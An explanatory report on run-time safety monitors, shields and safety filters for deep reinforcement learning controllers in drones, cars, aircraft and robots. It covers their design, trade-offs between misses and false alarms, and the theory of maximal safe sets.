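# Safety monitors for deep reinforcement learning in cyber-physical systems, and why perfect monitors are unrealistic

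## What is a safety monitor, and what does it watch?

A safety monitor is a component, usually software, that watches an automatic controller while a machine is running and raises an alarm or takes over when the controller is about to cause harm. Engineers fit monitors to aircraft, cars, spacecraft and robots. This report covers controllers built with deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls a physical process. The example throughout is a small delivery drone that leaves a depot with a parcel and must fly between buildings to an address without hitting anything.

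### Learning by trial and error

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) introduce the subject with such a drone. They divide the map into a grid. The state is the cell that the drone occupies, and the actions are moves to the north, east, south or west. After each action, the environment returns an observation of the new state and a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The learner, called the agent, keeps adjusting its policy to collect more reward over a whole flight.

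Wind makes the outcome of a move uncertain. If the drone chooses north in the cell labelled 4A, it arrives in 4B with some probability p. With probability 1 − p, a south-westerly wind pushes it diagonally into 5B, where a building stands. The standard mathematical model of this problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of these transition probabilities and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A drone that enters a cell at full speed will behave differently from one that drifts into it, so a realistic model has to include speed as well as position in the state.

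*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of what the agent maximises, which is the expected value of the return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Each r is the reward at one step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a drone gains 100 points for a delivery, loses 100 for a collision and loses 1 for every move. Flying through a gap between two buildings takes 6 moves, with a 5 per cent chance of hitting a wall on the last one. A detour takes 20 moves and carries no risk. With γ set to 1, the gap is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 6 = 84 points on average and the detour is worth 100 − 20 = 80, so the best policy flies through the gap. If the designer raises the collision penalty to 200, the gap is worth 79 and the best policy takes the detour.

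At the start of training, the agent has none of these figures and has to gather them by trying actions to see what they do, which is called exploration. Taking the action that has worked best so far is called exploitation. A common approach is to exploit most of the time and occasionally pick a random action. In cell 4A, that random action may well be the one that ends at the wall.

### What the neural network adds

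The grid in this example has 36 cells and four actions, so a table with 144 entries could hold everything the agent has learned about them, and anyone could read it to see where the drone would fly. A table for a real drone would be far too large. Describing the motion of a four-rotor aircraft takes about twelve numbers (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation), and dividing each into 100 steps gives 10²⁴ cells.

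Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in sensor readings, which can include camera images, and outputs an action or a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to a high return become more likely. Because similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, the network also produces an action for states that never came up in training.

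However, a neural network is harder to interpret than a table. Changing one entry in a table alters the drone's behaviour in one cell, whereas changing one weight can alter it slightly almost everywhere. No single weight contains a rule such as "stay two metres from walls", even if the drone has kept two metres away in every test flight. An engineer can feed a state into the network and look at the output, but can infer little for certain from it about what the network would do in the same alley in lower light or a stronger gust.

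### Software attached to a moving object

*Cyber Physical Systems* (Lee, 2008) defines these systems as integrations of computation with physical processes, usually in a feedback loop. The software changes the drone's motion, and the motion changes what the software reads next. This has several consequences that don't arise in an ordinary program.

Because a drone has mass, it cannot stop instantly. At 10 metres per second, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. Its software must also respond in time. Lee points out that a C program can execute exactly as written and still fail by delivering its answer after the deadline, because the definition of C does not include timing. A drone can compute the correct avoidance manoeuvre and still collide because the manoeuvre comes half a second late.

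The software also works from imperfect information. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) distinguish the state of the robot and its surroundings from the robot's measurements, which can be noisy and miss objects hidden behind others. For example, a satellite position may be a metre off, and a delivery van may hide a child. Finally, some real-world harm is permanent, whereas a simulated drone that hits a wall can be reset. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure would kill people, damage property or cause other unacceptable harm, such as to the environment.

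### One control cycle with a monitor in place

A digital controller works in cycles, and its control rate is the number of cycles it completes per second. Suppose the drone's controller runs at 50 cycles per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each cycle. The drone is flying down a straight alley towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and it can avoid the wall only by braking.

The cycle begins with sensor readings, from which the software estimates that the wall is 12 metres away. The policy then proposes holding the present speed. The monitor checks this command, which would otherwise go straight to the motors. In the next 20 milliseconds the drone would cover 0.2 metres, leaving 11.8 metres to the wall. It needs 10 metres to stop, so the monitor lets the command through.

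Nine cycles later the wall is 10.2 metres away. One more cycle at full speed would leave exactly 10 metres, which is just enough to stop, so the monitor allows the command again. In the next cycle, the same command would leave 9.8 metres. The drone would still be well clear of the wall, but it would be in a dangerous state, one from which avoiding a collision is no longer guaranteed. The monitor therefore rejects the command and switches to a fallback, in this case full braking. The drone stops with no distance to spare, so a sensible designer would add a margin. The monitor watches the estimated state and the proposed action together, and checks whether the action would lead to a dangerous state.

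Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the arrangement into a compact form. A safety function φ(s, a) takes the value 1 if the monitor can verify action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The machine carries out

- a, if φ(s, a) = 1;
- ψ(s), a replacement action that is verifiably safe, if φ(s, a) = 0.

Some monitors return only this yes or no. The one in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes a state and an action and returns true or false. Others return a quantity. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines the monitor as a function that outputs a safety margin. In the alley, this margin would be the distance left after a full stop, which is 1.8 metres in the first cycle described above and less than zero in the one where the monitor intervenes.

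The fallback can be quite crude. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action such as braking or landing. Hobbs and colleagues describe two conventions for returning control to the policy. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the warning condition clears, so the machine in the alley could alternate between short bursts of braking and flying. A latched system keeps the fallback in control until the machine meets a separate release condition, such as a steady hover.

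*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this division of labour a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller has the skill to fly, but its commands reach the motors only if the conditions the monitor checks are met.

### Warning, replacing and restricting

A monitor may only sound an alarm, which does not help if nobody can respond. Hobbs and colleagues describe a near-accident in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter over Arizona while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft, but the student could not respond. Then an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions rolled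 the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The warnings and the recovery both depended on detecting that the ground was near, but only the recovery system could steer the aircraft. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models of the environment, also stresses that identifying an anomaly does not establish that the machine will recover in time. For the drone in the alley, an alarm on a remote operator's screen would be useful only if it came seconds earlier than a last-moment automatic intervention.

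A monitor that intervenes can sit in one of two places. In post-shielding, as in the alley example, it sits between the policy and the motors, checks each action the policy chooses and overwrites it if it is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement from projection. Replacement substitutes a safe action that may be unrelated to the original, such as a random safe action or an emergency stop. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the original, so if the policy chooses 10 metres per second and the fastest safe speed is 7, the monitor changes it to 7. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such filters check every command and routinely change unsafe ones, so a correction need not come with an alarm.

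In pre-shielding, the monitor gives the policy a list of the actions that are safe in the current state, and the policy picks one. In cell 4A, the list would leave out "north" if the designer allowed no risk of a collision. Krasowski and colleagues call this action masking, and Alshiekh and colleagues call it preemptive shielding. It leaves the final decision to the policy, which is better suited to delivering parcels than the monitor is, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Könighofer and colleagues observe that several popular algorithms have versions that accept one. Without such a version, they note, pre-shielding can be hard to add, while a post-shield can be added to almost any algorithm.

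### One idea under several names

Different research communities arrived at this arrangement separately and gave it different names. "Shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Control engineers use the term "safety filter", while "run-time assurance" is common in aerospace. Hobbs and colleagues list other names, including sandboxing, active safety and conflict resolution, and Hsu and colleagues complain that the split has led people to reinvent existing ideas under related names. The basic vocabulary also differs. A control engineer's "controller" and "control input" are the "policy" and "action" of reinforcement learning, and control engineers minimise a cost where reinforcement learning researchers maximise a reward. More recent work tends to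 treat the differently named methods as related. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), for example, presents shields, safety filters and the Simplex architecture as versions of a single pattern. Simplex is an older design that switches from an advanced controller to a simpler trusted one.

From here on the terms have these meanings:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
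| Safety monitor | Any separate component that judges the state or the proposed action at run time, whether it then raises an alarm or intervenes |
| Shield | A monitor that blocks or replaces actions and that designers compute from a formal, usually finite, model of the environment |
| Safety filter | The control-theory counterpart of a shield, usually for continuous quantities such as speed and thrust |
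| Run-time assurance | The whole safety arrangement around a controller: monitor, switching logic and fallback |
| Fallback | The action or backup controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes |
| Miss | The monitor passes an unsafe state or action as safe |
| False alarm | The monitor intervenes although the state or action was safe |

Hobbs and colleagues require run-time assurance to be able to alter an unsafe command, so an alarm on its own is a monitor but not run-time assurance.

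### During training and after it

A monitor can run during training, after deployment, or both. During training the agent explores, so the actions it proposes are sometimes close to random. If it trains on a real drone, the monitor is there to prevent damage to the aircraft. In a simulator a crash wastes only computing time, so a team may let the policy crash and add the monitor later. By deployment the policy is trained and designers have often frozen it. The monitor then checks its actions in whatever weather and traffic the drone encounters.

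A monitor that intervenes during training also changes what the agent learns. Suppose the policy proposes north, a post-shield substitutes west and the drone delivers its parcel. If the learning algorithm credits the reward to "north", it reinforces the action that the monitor blocked. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action the drone actually carried out. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalising the agent each time the monitor stepped in improved training in their experiments, which included stabilising a simulated four-rotor drone.

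When the shield is added also affects performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares agents that trained under a shield with agents that received one only after training, on problems that include cruise control and an oil pump. It calls these agents "pre-shielded" and "post-shielded", but here the prefixes refer to when the shield was added, not to its place in the loop as above. The agents that trained under the shield did better because they had learned a good strategy within its restrictions, while the others could have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield then had to keep interrupting. However, Könighofer and colleagues note that an agent doesn't need to learn what the shield already enforces, so a drone that never had to learn to keep away from walls will probably always need its monitor.

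## Why is a monitor the usual choice in robotics and transport?

A monitor is one of several ways to keep the drone clear of walls. Könighofer and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into three families: changing the reward to favour safe actions, adding a second cost function that the agent must keep low, and blocking unsafe actions at run time. Once training has finished, developers can also test the policy or prove mathematically that its outputs meet a requirement. The weaknesses of the other methods explain much of the interest in monitors.

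### Penalties and cost budgets

The simplest method is to increase the penalty for a collision, K. The drone that must choose between a risky gap and a safe detour gets 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per move. If it has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wall in the gap, the gap is worth 89 − 0.05K points on average. The detour is worth 80, so the best policy takes the detour once K exceeds 180. If the chance of a collision is really 2 per cent, the gap is worth 92 − 0.02K, and K has to exceed 600. The designer therefore needs to know the collision risk before choosing the penalty.

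A very large penalty does not solve this problem. Suppose K is a million and even the detour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. Each delivery attempt then loses about 920 points on average, so the best policy is to leave the parcel in the depot. Hobbs and colleagues object more generally that safety rewards are hard to weight, can harm performance in unintended ways, and provide no guarantees once the machine is operating. The agent also has to hit some walls, at least in simulation, to learn the penalty for a collision.

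Constrained reinforcement learning treats safety as a constraint instead of as part of the reward. The agent maximises its expected return E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of one flight and d is the limit on its expected value. If each collision adds 1 to C and d is 0.01, the constraint allows at most one collision per hundred flights on average. A designer can discuss that limit with a regulator more easily than a penalty of 180 points.

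However, the limit applies to the average number of collisions per flight. Without the collision penalty in the reward, the gap is worth 89 points and the detour 80. Flying through the gap every time would cause an average of 0.05 collisions per flight, five times the limit. Flying through it on one flight in five causes 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which meets the limit exactly and earns an average of 81.8 points, more than the detour alone. This is the best policy the constraint allows, and it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash over 100 flights.

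An average also doesn't distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. Suppose each second within two metres of a wall has a cost of 1, a crash has a cost of 100, and the budget is 1 per flight. A policy that spends one second near a wall on every flight has the same expected cost as one that keeps its distance but crashes once in a hundred flights, and both meet the budget.

Setting the budget to zero would rule out collisions in principle, but the learner estimates the cost from a limited number of flights. A policy that crashes once in 10,000 flights has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 without a crash. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes these limits as "soft constraints". It lists no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns no model of its environment.

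### Testing and proof

Testing finds many faults, and responsible teams always do it, but it cannot cover everything. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) points out that a deep reinforcement learning agent can meet so many states and scenarios that tests cannot be relied on to uncover every corner case. The problem is worse in industries that demand very high reliability. Hobbs and colleagues note that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of about one in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. If the developers retrain the policy in the meantime, their evidence describes a controller that is no longer in use.

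Formal verification means trying to prove that a property holds in every case. The engineer states the property, such as "whenever the drone is flying at 10 metres per second with a wall less than 10 metres ahead, the network outputs full braking". A program then searches for a proof that no input meeting those conditions produces any other output.

The difficulty comes from how common networks are built. Many use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit has two modes. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes a walking robot trained with a network of this type. The network is modest by current standards, with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, but these 896 units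 allow up to 2⁸⁹⁶ combinations of modes, a number with 270 digits.

Verification programs can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but this isn't guaranteed to be quick. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe the problem as NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method finds one or rules it out in polynomial time for every network. Even a successful proof covers only the network's outputs. To show that the drone will miss the wall, the engineer must combine the proof with a model of how the drone moves. The engineer must also redo the proof about the network whenever training changes the weights.

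### What a separate monitor offers

In the alley, the monitor's whole task is to check one inequality:

v²/(2a) + v·Δt ≤ distance to the wall

Here v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and Δt the length of a control cycle. At 10 metres per second, the left side comes to 10.2 metres. An engineer can check this formula by hand, whereas the walking robot's policy has roughly 180,000 weights. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify because it doesn't have to carry out the mission, so engineers can ignore everything that makes the main controller complicated.

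The monitor is this simple only if it has a reliable measurement of the distance. If that measurement comes from a second neural network that interprets camera images, part of the verification problem has moved into the perception software. Hobbs and colleagues also ask who checks the monitor. The usual answer is to keep the switching logic and the fallback simple enough to verify, since a second monitor would also need checking.

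The check does not refer to the policy's weights, so it remains valid after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues say that developers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This particularly suits learned controllers, which developers may want to retrain after every round of tests.

A monitor also works when the controller is a black box. Zolfagharian and colleagues observe that testers and safety engineers usually have no access to an agent's internal structure or training data. Hobbs and colleagues describe an extreme case at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload their own programs to control small wheeled robots over the internet. Checking each program in advance would take the staff far too long, so a safety filter monitors the commands that the programs issue and adjusts any that would make robots collide.

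The policy's quality still matters. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety when there is already some confidence in the main controller. If the monitor has to override the policy every few seconds to prevent a crash, the drone can't make its deliveries.

### From Simplex to the fighter jet

The idea of backing up a controller that isn't fully trusted with one that is predates deep reinforcement learning. The Simplex papers that Hobbs and colleagues cite begin in 1995, and the early ones deal with industrial control software that engineers wanted to upgrade while it was running. The new software might perform better but contain faults, so Simplex keeps a simple, verified controller ready and switches to it if the system is about to violate a safety limit. A neural network can serve as the complex controller without any change to the design.

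Engineers have since disagreed about how much of this needs verification. Some verify the fallback thoroughly, along with the monitor and the switch. Others assume nothing about the fallback and have the monitor check each escape route the fallback proposes. If the fallback fails to find a safe new route, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. This second approach allows even a neural network to propose the routes.

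Aviation adopted the switching design in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in autumn 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path, with a safety margin, meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Auto GCAS shows that a monitor can work in service, but its main controller is a human pilot, so it provides no evidence about learned policies.

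Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots would have switched off a system that repeatedly took over the controls. In one study that Hobbs and colleagues report, a pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. In 1995 the designers therefore asked test pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. They concluded that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

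More recent filters avoid the abrupt switch. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The margin h measures how far the aircraft would stay inside its limits if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and β sets how early the filter starts to act. When β is 1, the backup gets 5 per cent of the weight at a margin of 3, about half at a margin of 0.7, and full control at a margin of zero.

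The team flew this filter in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the filter completed all 14 test points. It held the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The aircraft exceeded the acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because the control system took a moment to carry out each corrected command. The filter's mathematical model treated the aircraft as a single point and left out the wind.

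### Learned controllers behind monitors

The X-62A has also carried learned controllers. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flight tests in December 2022 in which AI agents flew the jet through combat manoeuvres against simulated opponents. According to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the algorithms from the agency's air combat programme went from simulated dogfights to a real aircraft in less than three years. In September 2023, agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and Edwards Air Force Base says the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

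Shield AI, one of the contractors, used extensive reinforcement learning to train its agents, according to its *Autonomy for the World* (2025). Aerospace America reports that two other companies and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory also supplied agents, but not how they trained them.

The flights show why it helps to have a monitor that still works after the agent is retrained. An official told AFRL that the jet's "safety trip system" let the team update an agent with flight data and fly the new version within hours. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Few test programmes could realistically recertify a fighter's controller that often.

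The monitor's contribution to the safety record is harder to determine. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that fail-safes were in place and that the jet never violated human norms for safe flight. Aerospace America reports that the two pilots on board never had to take over. Neither Aerospace America nor AFRL reports how often the automatic trip disengaged an agent, so the agents may have flown safely by themselves, or the trip may have stopped them in time.

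The filter that Singletary and colleagues flew has not had the same test. In earlier work from the same group, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning flew behind a related filter, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The network had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, which is much gentler than a dogfight. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) moved closer to hardware by using drones as stand-ins for spacecraft, with run-time assurance around a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning.

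Cai and colleagues let a four-legged robot keep learning while it walked through real forests. Its policy was trained with DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. A separate module that does not learn took control whenever the robot came within 1.2 metres of an obstacle or its body was more than 15 centimetres above or below its normal height. The policy regained control once the robot was back within these limits.

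Cai and colleagues compared their system, CogRun, with three earlier methods that also put a trusted fallback behind a learning controller. In one experiment, the policy turned camera images directly into movement commands over 20 consecutive trips. A "dead zone" here is ground that the robot can reach but cannot cross safely.

| Method | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
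| CogRun | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Real-DRL | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Every row describes a robot with a fallback, yet in three of the four rows the robot fell or collided on nearly half its trips. A fallback alone evidently does not keep a walking robot upright on loose stones. The experiment does not isolate what helped CogRun, because CogRun also differs from the others in how it learns. Twenty trips are also too few to establish a low accident rate.

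### What interventions do to learning

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a monitor that overwrites actions during training can slow exploration. Suppose the drone is in a tight corner where three of its four moves are unsafe, and the monitor replaces each of them with a hover. Three-quarters of its random tries then teach it only what happens when it hovers. Könighofer and colleagues suggest substituting a safe action similar to the one the agent chose, or the action the agent ranked second.

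Intervention can also credit a reward to the wrong action, as when the policy chooses north but the fallback flies the drone west and the parcel is delivered. CogRun handles this by keeping one memory of the learning policy's actions and their results, and another of what the fallback did when it was in control. Each reward therefore stays attached to the action the robot carried out. Training draws on both memories, so the policy also learns from successful rescues. Cai and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward while the fallback is active, which discourages the policy from relying on it.

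Timing is another complication. In CogRun the policy chooses an action 20 times a second and the fallback 200 times, so ten corrections can fall within one of the policy's decisions. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) simulated the agent and the monitor running at different frequencies to find the best balance between learning and safety. Their monitor enforced limits on position, speed, orientation, temperature and power at the same time.

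According to Könighofer and colleagues, an algorithm that would converge on a solution without a shield will, in theory, also converge with one, as long as the shield's corrections do not change over time. The agent experiences a fixed shield as part of its environment. That condition fails if engineers keep adjusting the monitor during training, for example by relaxing it as the agent improves. Convergence also does not guarantee a good solution. In theory a perfect monitor does not reduce final performance, but one that closes a safe alley will always make the drone take a longer route.

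Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor is one more component to buy, test and certify, that it can fail, and that it gives attackers another point of entry.

### How common are monitors?

Hobbs and colleagues write that run-time assurance is emerging as "the dominant approach" to enforcing safety in real-world autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. They attribute its rise partly to faster computers, which can now simulate an escape manoeuvre while the machine is moving, and partly to controllers that have become too complicated to verify by older methods. Their examples include lane keeping, air traffic control, walking robots, robot arms and spacecraft. They also include emergency braking and driver assistance in cars, where the main controller is normally a person.

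This list of applications supports the view that monitors are common, but it comes from a tutorial by specialists in the technique and does not count how many systems use something else. Schoellig and colleagues survey learning-based control more broadly and give safety filters a less prominent place. For reinforcement learning with a learned model, they list filters as one source of safety alongside constrained learning and two kinds of mathematical certificate, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions. Some of these overlap with monitors, since many safety filters are built from barrier functions.

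Other methods are the usual choice in several settings. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a monitor where a simple controller can do the job, where engineers can exhaustively verify the main controller, or where failure would do no serious harm. Model predictive control builds stated limits into the controller itself. It repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions within these limits and carries out the first. Schoellig and colleagues list versions that stay within these limits despite bounded errors in the model.

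Penalties remain the natural choice for training in simulation, and Cai and colleagues observe that most AI-driven robots still learn offline and then run a fixed policy once deployed. Monitors and penalties can also be used together. CogRun, for example, has a fallback and also penalises its robot for walking close to trees.

The case that monitors are the usual choice is therefore strongest for machines that can do serious damage and whose main controller is too complicated to verify. For controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, the physical examples here are test flights with pilots on board, laboratory drones and a research robot in a forest. The monitor with years of routine service, Auto GCAS, protects human pilots.

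## What would it mean to capture every unsafe state?

A car on a single-lane road is approaching a stationary lorry. The car can brake but has no room to swerve. Like the drone in the alley, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its braking deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and a braking deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres.

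Now suppose the gap is only 20 metres. The car has not hit the lorry yet, but a collision is already certain, because even with full braking from this moment it will reach the lorry at about 9 metres per second. A monitor that intervenes only when the gap falls below 5 metres would treat this state as safe, along with every other state in which the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap between 5 and 25 metres. By the time the monitor intervenes, full braking can only reduce the impact speed to about 18 metres per second.

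Raising the threshold to 25 metres would fix the problem at 20 metres per second and create others:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop | Errors of a 5-metre threshold | Errors of a 25-metre threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 m | False alarms from 1 to 5 m | False alarms from 1 to 25 m |
| 10 | 6.25 m | Misses from 5 to 6.25 m | False alarms from 6.25 to 25 m |
| 20 | 25 m | Misses from 5 to 25 m | None |
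| 30 | 56.25 m | Misses from 5 to 56.25 m | Misses from 25 to 56.25 m |

No fixed distance works at every speed. A monitor that compares the gap with v²/(2b) makes no errors in this example because it is assumed to have the exact gap, speed and braking power.

### Failure states, dangerous states and the largest safe set

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines these ideas precisely. It starts with the failure set F, which contains every state that already violates a safety requirement. A state s is in F if g(s) < 0, where g is a margin function. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, g is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a clearance of 2 centimetres.

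A designer can write down the failure set without knowing how the car moves, but the dangerous states also depend on the car's physics. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the requirement because it has not hit the wall, but with the brakes assumed above it would need about 125 metres to stop.

Control engineers separate dangerous states from safe ones using controlled-invariant sets. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, the controller has some action that is sure to keep the machine in the set. The states in which the car is parked clear of the lorry form such a set, since the car can stay parked. The states with a gap of at least 5 metres do not, because a car with a gap of 6 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second will end up closer than 5 metres whatever the driver does.

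The union of two controlled-invariant sets is also controlled-invariant, because the action that worked in each state before still works. So there is a largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures, which Oh and colleagues write as Ω\*. Hobbs and colleagues call it the viability kernel, and *Safety with Agency* (2025) calls it the maximal safe set. For a car moving towards the lorry, Ω\* consists of the states in which the gap is at least v²/(2b). The edge of this set is v = √(2b × gap), the highest safe speed for each gap.

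The dangerous states are those outside both Ω\* and F. Oh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy starting from one of them can guarantee avoiding failure forever. If some policy could, the set of all states from which it is guaranteed to avoid failure would also contain every state it might reach next, since otherwise it would have some chance of failing. That set would therefore be controlled-invariant, and adding it to Ω\* would make a larger safe set. This is impossible because Ω\* is already the largest.

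The proof rules out certainty. When braking is uncertain, a car in a dangerous state may still stop in time by luck, but every dangerous state leads to a collision if the car's braking is known.

Ω\* also depends on which actions the machine can take. Suppose there is an empty lane beside the lorry, and the car can accelerate sideways as hard as it can brake. Moving 2 metres to the side takes about 0.7 seconds, during which the car travels 14 metres. If we ignore the time it needs to straighten up, a gap of 20 metres is now safe. A monitor whose only fallback is braking would still have to intervene at 25 metres, because braking any later would not prevent a collision.

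### The two conditions of a perfect filter

A monitor that controls the car must also determine which actions are safe. Oh and colleagues call an action safe in state s if every state that could follow it lies in Ω\*, and write the set of these actions as A_safe(s).

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 26 metres, and its controller issues a command every tenth of a second. If it holds its speed, it will have 24 metres left after one cycle and need 25 to stop. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it will have just over 24 metres left, which is barely enough to stop. The safe actions in this state are therefore to brake at anywhere from about 4 to the maximum of 8 metres per second squared.

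A filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the machine carries out. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions in every state s in Ω\*:

- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a. Every action that the machine carries out is safe.
- φ(s, a) = a for every a in A_safe(s). Every safe action passes unchanged.

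A perfect filter never misses an unsafe action, because every executed action must be safe, and never raises a false alarm, because safe actions must pass unchanged. In the example, it has to override a policy that proposes braking at 2 but not one that proposes braking at 5.

The definition allows either projection, which would change 2 to 4, or replacement, which might change 2 to 8. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) compare both kinds of filter in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* and find that projection gives smoother motion than switching to the strongest corrective action at the boundary.

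They also warn that a filter that waits until the last moment can fail if it switches even slightly late. If the car starts braking a tenth of a second after it reaches the 25-metre point, it has 23 metres left and hits the lorry at nearly 6 metres per second. Borquez and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a simulated rocket landing, where the filter was meant to keep the rocket in states from which it could still reach the pad. Although the simulation advanced in steps of half a millisecond, the least restrictive filter left the rocket slightly outside the target, which they attribute to the delay in switching. The definition from Oh and colleagues allows for the length of a control cycle because it tests the state that follows the action. The model has to include any further delay, such as the time the brakes take to respond.

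### Why catching everything is easy on its own

A monitor that never lets a car leave its parking space has no misses. A monitor that orders full braking in every state of a moving car also has none, provided the car was in Ω\* when the monitor took over. A monitor that never intervenes has no false alarms. None of these monitors is useful for driving to work, so a designer has to consider both kinds of error.

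How much each error matters depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the ground-collision system on the F-16, whose pilots would not tolerate unnecessary recoveries, with the doors of a lift. A lift door that fails to detect a person can injure them, but one that reopens for no reason delays passengers by a few seconds, and they can usually take the stairs instead. A lift's designer can therefore accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss.

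*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) treats safety and restrictiveness as separate properties and describes a filter that errs almost entirely by blocking safe actions. Before passing an action, the filter predicts the next state and samples N sequences of later actions from there. If at least one sequence avoids failure, the filter passes the action and stores that sequence as a backup. If none does, the filter carries out the backup it stored earlier.

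Each backup sequence must end in a state where the machine can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. The sequences must therefore be longer than the stopping time, which for the car is 2.5 seconds, or 25 cycles. If the model is correct, a successful sequence proves that the action is safe, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that it is unsafe, because the filter may have missed a safe sequence. If 1 per cent of the possible sequences are safe and the filter samples 200 at random, there is a 13 per cent chance that it finds no safe sequence and intervenes unnecessarily. Sampling 1,000 would cut that chance to about 0.004 per cent but would require more computation in every cycle.

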